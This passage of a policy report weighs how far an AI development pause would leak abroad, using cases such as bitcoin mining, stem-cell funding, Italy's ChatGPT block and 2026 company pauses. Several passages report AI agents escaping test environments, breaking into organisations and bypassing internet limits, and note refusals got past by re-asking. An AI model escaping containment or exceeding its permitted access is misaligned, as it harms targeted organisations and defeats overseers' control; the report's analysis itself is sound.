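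Know-how spread much faster than hardware. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and it performed about as well. According to Egan, many people believe that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs or picked up OpenAI's methods through informal conversations in Silicon Valley. Gomes takes R1 as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent other countries from building highly capable models. That seems right, but export controls would still be useful to a pausing country if they kept hardware scarce enough abroad to slow down developers who relocated.

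#### Controls on every possible host

The controls on China are easier to sustain than those a pause would require, because they apply mainly to one rival. To keep hardware from reaching developers who moved abroad, a pausing US would have to restrict sales to every country that might take them in, including allies.

The US government briefly tried something close to this. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced large AI partnerships in the Gulf in May instead, and had withdrawn the limits by July. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, equal to more than 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. An export ban adopted on the first day of a pause wouldn't bring back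 chips already delivered, and a developer looking to relocate could offer to rent them.

Controls also encourage the affected country to make its own chips. China has invested close to $100 billion through one state fund alone, according to Egan. Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so China's chipmaking has had little effect on the balance so far. It matters more for a pause of five or ten years than for a pause of one year.

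### Researchers who lost their funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, and scientists learned to keep lines of them alive in the laboratory in the late 1990s. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Research on newer lines stayed legal, but scientists had to find private or state money and keep the work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

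Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by following citations to 16 founding papers in the field. A later paper that cites one of these is probably building on the research, and its author's address shows where. They compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes, which had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998 and spread abroad at a similar rate, but faced no new restrictions. If American papers declined relative to foreign ones by more in stem-cell research than in RNA interference, the difference is a reasonable estimate of the policy's effect.

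In 2001, American output was about 51 per cent below the level implied by the comparison. It was 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically detectable. Earlier counts by Levine, which Furman and colleagues discuss, also showed the US falling behind after 2001.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the August decision to explain much of it, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when scientists didn't know what the new government would allow. Companies might likewise slow down or begin moving work abroad while a law to pause AI was still under debate, so a measurement that started when the law took effect would miss part of the shift.

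#### How the work recovered

Most of the recovery occurred at well-funded institutions. Output at the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then returned almost to normal, while other American institutions had only partly recovered by 2007. The richest universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in donations by 2006. State governments also promised funds, but little of that money had arrived by the time the recovery began.

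Collaboration with scientists abroad also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much further. A partner in Britain, Israel or Singapore could work with cell lines that an American laboratory couldn't use with federal money.

The restrictions seem to have changed how Americans did the research more than they moved it abroad. If foreign scientists had taken over the work that Americans dropped, stem-cell research outside the US should have grown faster than RNA interference research there. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that it did. Their test starts from only 16 papers, so it could have missed a moderate increase, and paper counts don't measure how many scientists emigrated. Several governments did try to use the American restrictions to get ahead, but they had much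 less money to offer than even the limited amount available in the US.

Leakage across borders was probably low for the first few years, and the rule lost its effect mainly because it exempted private money. A legal ban on frontier AI development would have no such exemption. But large AI companies are more like Harvard than a small university. They have the money and lawyers to find whatever routes the law leaves open, and joint projects with foreign laboratories would be an obvious one.

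### Research jobs and American visas

Many foreign engineers and scientists in the US hold an H-1B, a temporary visa that an employer requests for a particular worker. A company that can't get one may hire someone at an office abroad instead. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) tested this by matching companies' visa records to official surveys of their employment in other countries.

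She measured the effect in two ways. The first used the 2004 cut in the annual limit on H-1B visas, which affected companies more if they relied heavily on the visas. The second used the lotteries that the government held in years with too many applications, in which some companies lost visas by chance. Both methods showed that companies short of visas hired more people at their existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. Chicago Policy Review's *Restricting Immigration Leads US Employers to Move Jobs Elsewhere* reports a 27 per cent larger rise in foreign employment at companies that depended heavily on the visas.

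The published version of *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) estimates that the average multinational hires 0.4 people abroad for each rejected visa. At the companies with the widest international operations, the figure is 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada, and research-intensive jobs were most affected.

With a figure of 0.4, the other 60 per cent of the work may still have been done in the US, because a company might have hired an American instead or the rejected applicant might have found a job with another employer. The estimate also covers only individual posts in companies whose main research continued in the US. A pause would stop the whole project, which gives a company a stronger reason to move, but it would have to move a team rather than add a few posts in Toronto. Glennon notes that most companies keep research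 close to headquarters because experienced staff pass on much of what they know in person.

The study still suggests that leading AI companies could move researchers more easily than most, since they already have foreign offices. It also suggests an unusually clear way to prevent this kind of leakage. A US law could bind American companies wherever they operate, so it would still cover a job that moved from California to Canada within the same company. Researchers could then resign and join a foreign company, but they would have to leave their employer's code, data and chips behind. Whether researchers move with their company or join a new one also affects *k*, because a team that moves with its company probably keeps similar safety practices, while a new employer may have very different ones.

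### How closely frontier AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI is much harder to move than bitcoin mining. Each mining rig works independently, so an owner can put a hundred in a container beside a gas well. The chips for a large training run have to work together and need experienced people to run them. Miners can also switch off instantly when electricity is scarce, which AI data centres can't yet do, according to an executive Philpot quotes. AI data centres therefore can't use some of the cheap, irregular power that draws miners to remote places.

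Bitcoin mining and AI compete for the same sites. Publicly listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and some expect most of their 2026 revenue to come from this work. A country with many bitcoin mines may therefore have land and power connections that an AI company could use. That would be somewhat faster than building from nothing, though the company would still need chips.

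A developer could rent a little computing power in many countries, but could continue frontier work in only a handful. In work that Gomes cites, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found public cloud data centres in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 30 of those countries, but some had only chips suited to running models, not training them.

The size of the country that imposes the ban also matters, because the rest of the world has to absorb whatever leaves. The table compares China's mining ban with the three possible pauses, assuming that half of the computing capacity in the pausing countries is used for AI development and the other half stays where it is to serve customers.

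| Restriction | Share of capacity in the restricted area | Extra capacity needed elsewhere to replace all the stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban | 44% | 79% |
| EU-only AI pause | under 5% | under 3% |
| US-only AI pause | 72% | 129% |
| Joint AI pause | about 77% | about 167% |

If capacity outside the US doubled every year and relocated developers got every new chip, they would still need about 14 months to replace all the development work that a US-only pause stopped, and about 17 months after a joint pause. In practice it would take considerably longer, because existing customers abroad would want most of the new chips and export controls would reduce the supply.

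#### Leakage from an EU-only pause

The US could easily absorb the little capacity that European developers would leave behind. The developers could also move to a country with experienced staff, plenty of investors and no ban, which scientists who wanted to leave the US in 2001 couldn't do. The closest comparison is with the most international companies in Glennon's study, which made up for rejected visas almost one for one. Leakage could well approach 100 per cent within a year or so.

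#### Leakage from a US-only pause

How much would move depends a good deal on whether the US also restricts chip exports. If it does, smuggling into China suggests that roughly 10 to 54 per cent of the missing hardware might get through over three years. Researchers could move faster than the hardware, but without enough chips they couldn't work at their old pace. This report's earlier illustrative figure of a quarter falls within that range and seems a reasonable guess for the first two or three years. It is probably too low for a pause without export controls, because companies could then ship their hardware to Europe, Canada or the Gulf, much as Chinese miners shipped theirs to Texas.

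The difference could decide whether a pause backfires. If *k* were 2.2, as in Gan's model after 18 months, leakage above 45 per cent would raise the total danger unless the pause also slowed developers elsewhere. The middle of the smuggling range, 22 per cent, is well below that threshold, but the top of the range and the estimate for bitcoin mining are above it. A US-only pause with weak export controls could therefore backfire through relocation alone if the work went to much less careful developers. If it went to Britain or the EU, *k* would presumably be closer to 1 and this would be unlikely.

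#### Leakage from a joint pause

Leakage should be lower than under a US-only pause, at least at first, because Europe would be closed to American developers and ASML would be under a participating government. The work that did leak might be more dangerous, though, because more of it would have to go to countries that aren't among America's usual allies.

The Gulf states would be the most likely new hosts. They have capital and energy, and the UAE agreement would supply the chips, so they are better prepared than Kazakhstan was in 2021 or the countries that welcomed stem-cell research were in 2001. But they depend on the US for those chips, so the American government could demand that they join the pause in return for further deliveries. Chinese miners who moved to Kazakhstan faced no comparable pressure from Beijing.

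## Partial restraint already seen in AI

No country has stopped frontier AI development, but some countries and companies have held back in smaller ways while others carried on. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, the EU has stricter AI rules than most of the world, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It lifted the block at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare them with people in Italy.

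Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site that stores programmers' code and records their changes to it. They compared the Monday to Thursday before the block with the Monday to Thursday after it, then checked how the change among Italians differed from that among users in Austria, France and Spain. This removes the effect of anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

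They found no significant effect on overall output. About 23 per cent of users produced something on a typical day, and the Italian figure rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the others, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But Italians closed about a third fewer issues (bug reports and requests for changes). Less experienced users got slightly more done without ChatGPT, perhaps because it had been giving them faulty code.

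*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, gave a much larger figure, a fall in output of around 50 per cent in the first two working days. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and judging by the sample sizes, these Italians would normally have published them on about 46 occasions in those two days, so about 23 of those were missing. Broader measures of output didn't fall significantly, and the 2024 study replaces this version.

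The block may have had more effect over a longer period. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' productivity by 6.4 per cent. The two studies' findings are compatible, because the shorter study would have missed any effect that took more than a few days to appear.

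Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than the trend in other EU countries predicted, on a scale where 100 is the peak for the period. Over the week they were 21 points higher on average. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent, while ordinary use of the network hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on VPN use itself, but interest in VPNs faded within days, which is consistent with people having found a way round the block.

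Italy's block on ChatGPT applied to the use of a finished product, and OpenAI could keep developing models in the US. A pause would leave existing models in service, so most users would have no reason to evade it. The Italian case would be more relevant if the EU tried to extend its pause abroad by barring new foreign models from its market. Europeans could probably reach those models as easily as Italians reached ChatGPT during the block.

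### What European rules changed

OpenAI made several changes to get ChatGPT back into Italy. It asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training, according to the Italian authority's announcement of 28 April 2023. A few days earlier, OpenAI had given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training, though it may have planned that change anyway.

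Other companies delayed or withheld products. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features from European iPhones, blaming an EU competition law, and it released them the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU because regulators there were too unpredictable. The licence it issued that September excluded people and companies based in the EU. Both companies had an interest in making European rules look burdensome. Neither stopped developing the products, so Europeans had less access to them while the worldwide pace of development stayed about the same.

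The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers models that companies sell in the EU, wherever they trained them, so a developer gains little by moving a training run abroad. There is no good evidence that the Act has driven frontier training out of Europe, but very little took place there before the Act.

It is also unclear how much the Act has changed companies' behaviour outside the EU. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which requires a written safety framework, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. These three companies' frameworks may not be an example of the Brussels effect, even though such frameworks usually cover a model in every market, because all three had published them before the Act became law.

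The Act's heavier duties, on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, would have been a better test, but they haven't taken effect. Days before they were due in August 2026, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A pause would cost European companies more than these duties would, so the postponement is a reason to doubt that the EU would maintain a pause for long on its own.

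### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop development, even alone, if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

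In June Anthropic called for a coordinated pause by the leading developers, including those in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports the company's view that a single laboratory that stopped would achieve much less, because its competitors would overtake it. Five days after the call, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan paper describes this as a mismatch between words and actions, but the release is consistent with Anthropic's stated view, since the company had called for a pause that other developers would join.

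#### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July 2026 its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

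The August pause was fairly narrow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and held its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could improve security. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

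A wider pause came later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was allowed to do in internal tests.

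Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how long this pause lasted. Altman and Brockman cited it as proof of the company's commitment to safety in an essay published on 30 November, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

#### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for several weeks.

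Anthropic's next pause delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the 30 November announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to make its next model better aligned and harder to steal, and wasn't responding to an incident. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

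Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's training delay, because they never saw the original start date and won't see training begin. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

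Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, about five times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a company acting alone.

### What rivals did in the same weeks

Other companies matched some of the promises. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff on 11 September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. The next day, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman agreed with it. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay too.

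But rivals kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, in the period when it had originally planned to start pretraining their successor.

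These releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of a pause, because models take months to build and most of the work must have come earlier. There is also little sign that one company's pause caused another's. Anthropic disclosed its August pause within two weeks of OpenAI's, but each company had its own security failures to deal with. On 30 November, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's delay with an essay on shared limits and a reminder of its own September pause, but it did not announce a new pause.

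#### The competitive cost

OpenAI's essay says the September pause was a real competitive setback, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It gives no figure. OpenAI also argues for shared standards so that more cautious companies aren't at a disadvantage, and emphasising the drawbacks of acting alone helps that argument.

Investors apparently weren't worried by Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

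Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Delaying public releases should protect the American lead over China, but a company that delays alone gets less of that benefit because its American rivals can keep releasing models. If all American companies had to delay releases equally, none would lose ground to another, which is an argument for a national rule even without China's participation.

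### How far a company can stand in for a country

A company that pauses alone is in much the same position as the EU would be. Its US rivals can carry on, probably with similar safety practices, so the pause does little to slow AI development worldwide or make the remaining work more dangerous. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the leading one stops, another should overtake it in that time. China would probably need about a year to catch up after a US-only pause.

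The company pauses were also too short to show how much followers depend on a leader. Even if every American company took part, a six-week halt would hold back the best score on Epoch AI's capability index by only about a point and a half, which is often within the margin of error. Any effect of Anthropic's delay on its released models would not appear until 2027, because pretraining had not started.

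The pauses are also a poor test of leakage. Few researchers would resign over a six-week delay, and no company would build a data centre abroad to avoid one. If a legal pause lasted a year or more, researchers might resign and companies might build abroad.

The companies also chose what to stop and when to start again, and they kept selling their existing products. A law would give them less choice, so it would probably cost them more and tempt them more to evade it. In these respects, a national pause would probably be harder than the experience of 2026 suggests.

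### China's response

Telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi in September that no company would actually slow down. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their pauses are true, that claim was at least partly wrong. But their pauses don't appear to have persuaded anyone in China to do the same.

On 2 December 2026, senior Chinese AI experts discussed the new essays at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report that the Free Press Journal summarised. He argued that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

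Gao and Gong both accepted some limits. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted companies to have to report incidents, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation. These positions overlap with Amodei's latest proposals, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors with little human involvement). An agreement on recursive self-improvement might therefore be easier to reach than one on a general slowdown.

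Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. An agreement that restricts only dangerous systems could therefore take effect too late.

A short company pause also leaves some reasons for Chinese distrust in place. Fudan University noted that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause three days after filing for its share sale, and that a company can claim to have slowed down while continuing to train in private. Outsiders still couldn't check the delay Anthropic announced in November. A legal halt with inspections might be more convincing, so the Chinese reaction to these pauses is only weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to such a halt.

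#### The dialogue with the US

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the US announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks. The two governments' next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither arrangement commits either country to slow AI development.

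By early December the status of both was unclear. The Free Press Journal reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at November's Apec summit in Shenzhen. Gong said that to put the incident channel into practice, the two sides needed to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report.

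## How fast the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks

LessWrong commenters who argued about small hardware in 2023 had to guess how quickly the hardware requirement would fall. One assumed compute per dollar would double every two and a half years. Researchers have since measured the fall in several ways, and most of their measurements show a much faster fall. The evidence is better for running a model than for training one.

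### Fitting a model into memory

The one-trillion-parameter model in the opening section needed 13 H100s because each parameter took up one byte, or 8 bits. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, known as quantisation, saves memory. The same model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 500 at 4 bits, which seven H100s can hold. Quantising to 4 bits usually makes a model slightly worse, and going below 4 bits usually makes it much worse.

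The best open-weight models are about this large or larger. Moonshot puts its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would fill about 1,500 gigabytes, or 19 H100s. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. Its 1.1 trillion parameters would fit on seven or eight H100s, also at 4 bits. freeCodeCamp warns that most teams who celebrate open models can't run them, citing the roughly 1,490 gigabytes that Z.AI's GLM-5 takes. That figure is for a 16-bit copy, though, and a 4-bit copy would take about a quarter as much.

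The worried commenter in the thread thought someone could hide ten chips in almost any room. By that standard, some of the best open-weight models already run on small hardware.

A user who accepts slow output could manage with even less hardware. Like most large models now, Ergo uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 55 billion. All its parameters still have to be in memory, but this can be the cheap, slow memory of an ordinary server. If that memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second, the server can produce at most about 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one conversation but far too slow for thousands of copies working at once.

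### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card lag behind the best models of any size. Its reference card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, after setting aside memory for the text the model is working on and some overhead.

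It then compared the trends in the two groups' scores. The models that fit on one card were 6.3 months behind on a general index, a little over seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind in users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an Arena rating of 1,275. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 reached 1,286 with 27 billion parameters. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, an estimate OpenAI has never confirmed, Gemma 2 was about one sixty-seventh the size.

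The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The 40-billion-parameter limit is also for a model that works with only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they answer, and the memory needed for that would lower the limit to about 25 billion.

Epoch AI's data also end in August 2025, and small models seem to have done worse on newer tests. According to Tom's Hardware, the leading model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while two of the better models that people can run at home scored 20. In Epoch AI's table from the previous year, GPT-5 scored 69 on an earlier version of the index and the best small model scored 53. The index has since become harder, so the lower scores don't show that small models got worse, but they do suggest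 that the earlier scores partly reflected easy tests.

In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), a programmer ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. Each passed 80 to 84 of 87 routine checks, such as extracting data and writing short functions. The smallest also took some harder tests. It got 7 to 9 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions right and completed 3 to 5 of 6 multi-step tasks. These are one person's tests on one machine, but a model that fails some of these multi-step tasks is unlikely to run a hacking campaign by itself.

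In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 gaming card by late 2027, and he called his forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from February 2026 on some hacking tests. So even this optimistic forecast implies that frontier hacking ability takes about 22 months to reach a gaming card, roughly twice the longest of Epoch AI's average lags.

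*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for part of this fall, so the hardware needed for a given score shrinks more slowly than the price.

### How soon the weights become public

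Someone who wants to run a frontier-level model on their own hardware, however large, has to either steal a copy or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier edition of its comparison put the lag at three months.

Raschka used a different index and counted the days between each open-weight release and the first public closed model that scored at least as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026.

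By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, since no better open-weight model had appeared. It would have been 93 days whether Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly or vastly better than its predecessor, because a lag measured in days can only grow by one day at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which suggests that the gap may take considerably longer than three months to close.

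#### Hacking ability

General test scores are a poor measure of danger, so comparisons of hacking ability are more relevant. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones in two ways.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to problems for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The other test used simulated networks and included a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

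So open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on one of the networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again.

The simulated networks had nobody defending them. Also, a low price per token doesn't mean the model fits on small hardware. The slow server described above would take about 11 weeks to write 100 million tokens. An actual attack using that many tokens would take less time, because much of the total is text the model reads, which is faster than writing.

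AISI warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first evidence suggests that matching it will take longer. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published results for Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. Raschka put the same model only 95 days behind the frontier on general ability.

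AsiaOne reports that Moonshot says it reduced the hacking ability of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing it. That may help if the company removed knowledge from the model. If it only trained the model to refuse, anyone with the weights can probably undo the change. AISI notes that such safeguards are often easy to reverse.

### Harms that need very little hardware

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, examined harms that don't need a frontier model. He first measured how quickly models were shrinking. He averaged the scores on six tests for each of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. He then took all the models that had beaten a given average by a certain date and found their 25th-percentile size. For an average of 35 per cent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

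At that rate, the opening section's estimate of 8 to 33 years until someone could hide a dangerous AI would fall to one to four years. But 35 per cent is a modest score on a leaderboard where the best model scored 52 per cent, and a model that reaches it may be of little practical use. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold fall happened over roughly the year before that.

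Puri then estimated how much hardware a criminal or propagandist would need. He chose past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and fake images, including automated posts during the Brexit campaign and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He divided each case into pieces of text, audio and images, and measured the processing power and memory speed that small models needed to generate them on an older Nvidia chip, the V100. Because post lengths, image resolutions and other details were uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many combinations of values.

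A single V100 or an Apple desktop chip could meet most of the estimates, and neither is subject to US export controls. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, exceeded the highest estimate for every campaign. Puri also found that common legitimate jobs, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system, needed more compute than any of the attacks. A limit low enough to prevent the attacks would also prevent much ordinary business and research.

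He measured whether the hardware could produce the material, not whether the material would fool anyone. He assumed the use of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledged that nobody has fully proved they are good enough. There is some evidence that they are. In one experiment he cites, an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

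The study supports the small-hardware argument as it applies to fraud and propaganda. No AI pause would prevent these, because existing models are good enough for them and would stay in use. The study is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a model that can write a convincing scam email may be far from able to design a pathogen or escape human control.

### How fast training requirements fall

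A model small enough to run on a gaming card may still have required a large cluster to train. Developers now train models with around 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens or more. By the rule of thumb from the opening section, that takes about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 37 years on ten H100s. We therefore can't use the one-card lag to estimate when someone could train a comparable model on hardware that fits in a back room.

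Estimates of how quickly training requirements fall vary a great deal:

- **About 3 times a year.** Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for a given level halved roughly every eight months.
- **About 6 times a year.** Epoch AI combined its capability index with estimates of how much compute developers used for each model, and separated the gains from more compute from the gains from better methods.
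- **Between 16 and 60 times a year.** This range comes from looking at the least compute that anyone has needed to reach a given score, and how that minimum falls after the first model gets there.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different kinds of ability. How well a model predicts the next word reflects little of the later stages of training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Scores on capability tests do reflect those stages, which developers have improved a lot since 2023.

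The highest estimates also apply only to followers, which need less training compute because they can learn from the methods and outputs of a leader that has already used much more. A developer trying to reach a capability for the first time can't expect the compute it needs to fall 16-fold a year.

Reasoning models reach higher scores partly by using more computation per answer. A newer model that needs a tenth of the training computation but ten times as much per answer counts as a tenfold improvement in training, even though it is harder to run on a small machine. Developers may also have tuned the cheapest models for the tests.

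#### A 10,000-fold reduction

In the opening section's example, 15,000 H100s took between five and six months to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation required fell 10,000-fold, one or two H100s could do the training in about the same time. The table shows how many years that fall would take at each rate. The last column assumes that chips also double in speed every two years, so the number of chips needed falls faster than the amount of computation needed.

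| Yearly reduction in training compute | Years to a 10,000-fold reduction | Years if chips improve as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 times | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 60 times | 2.2 | 2.1 |

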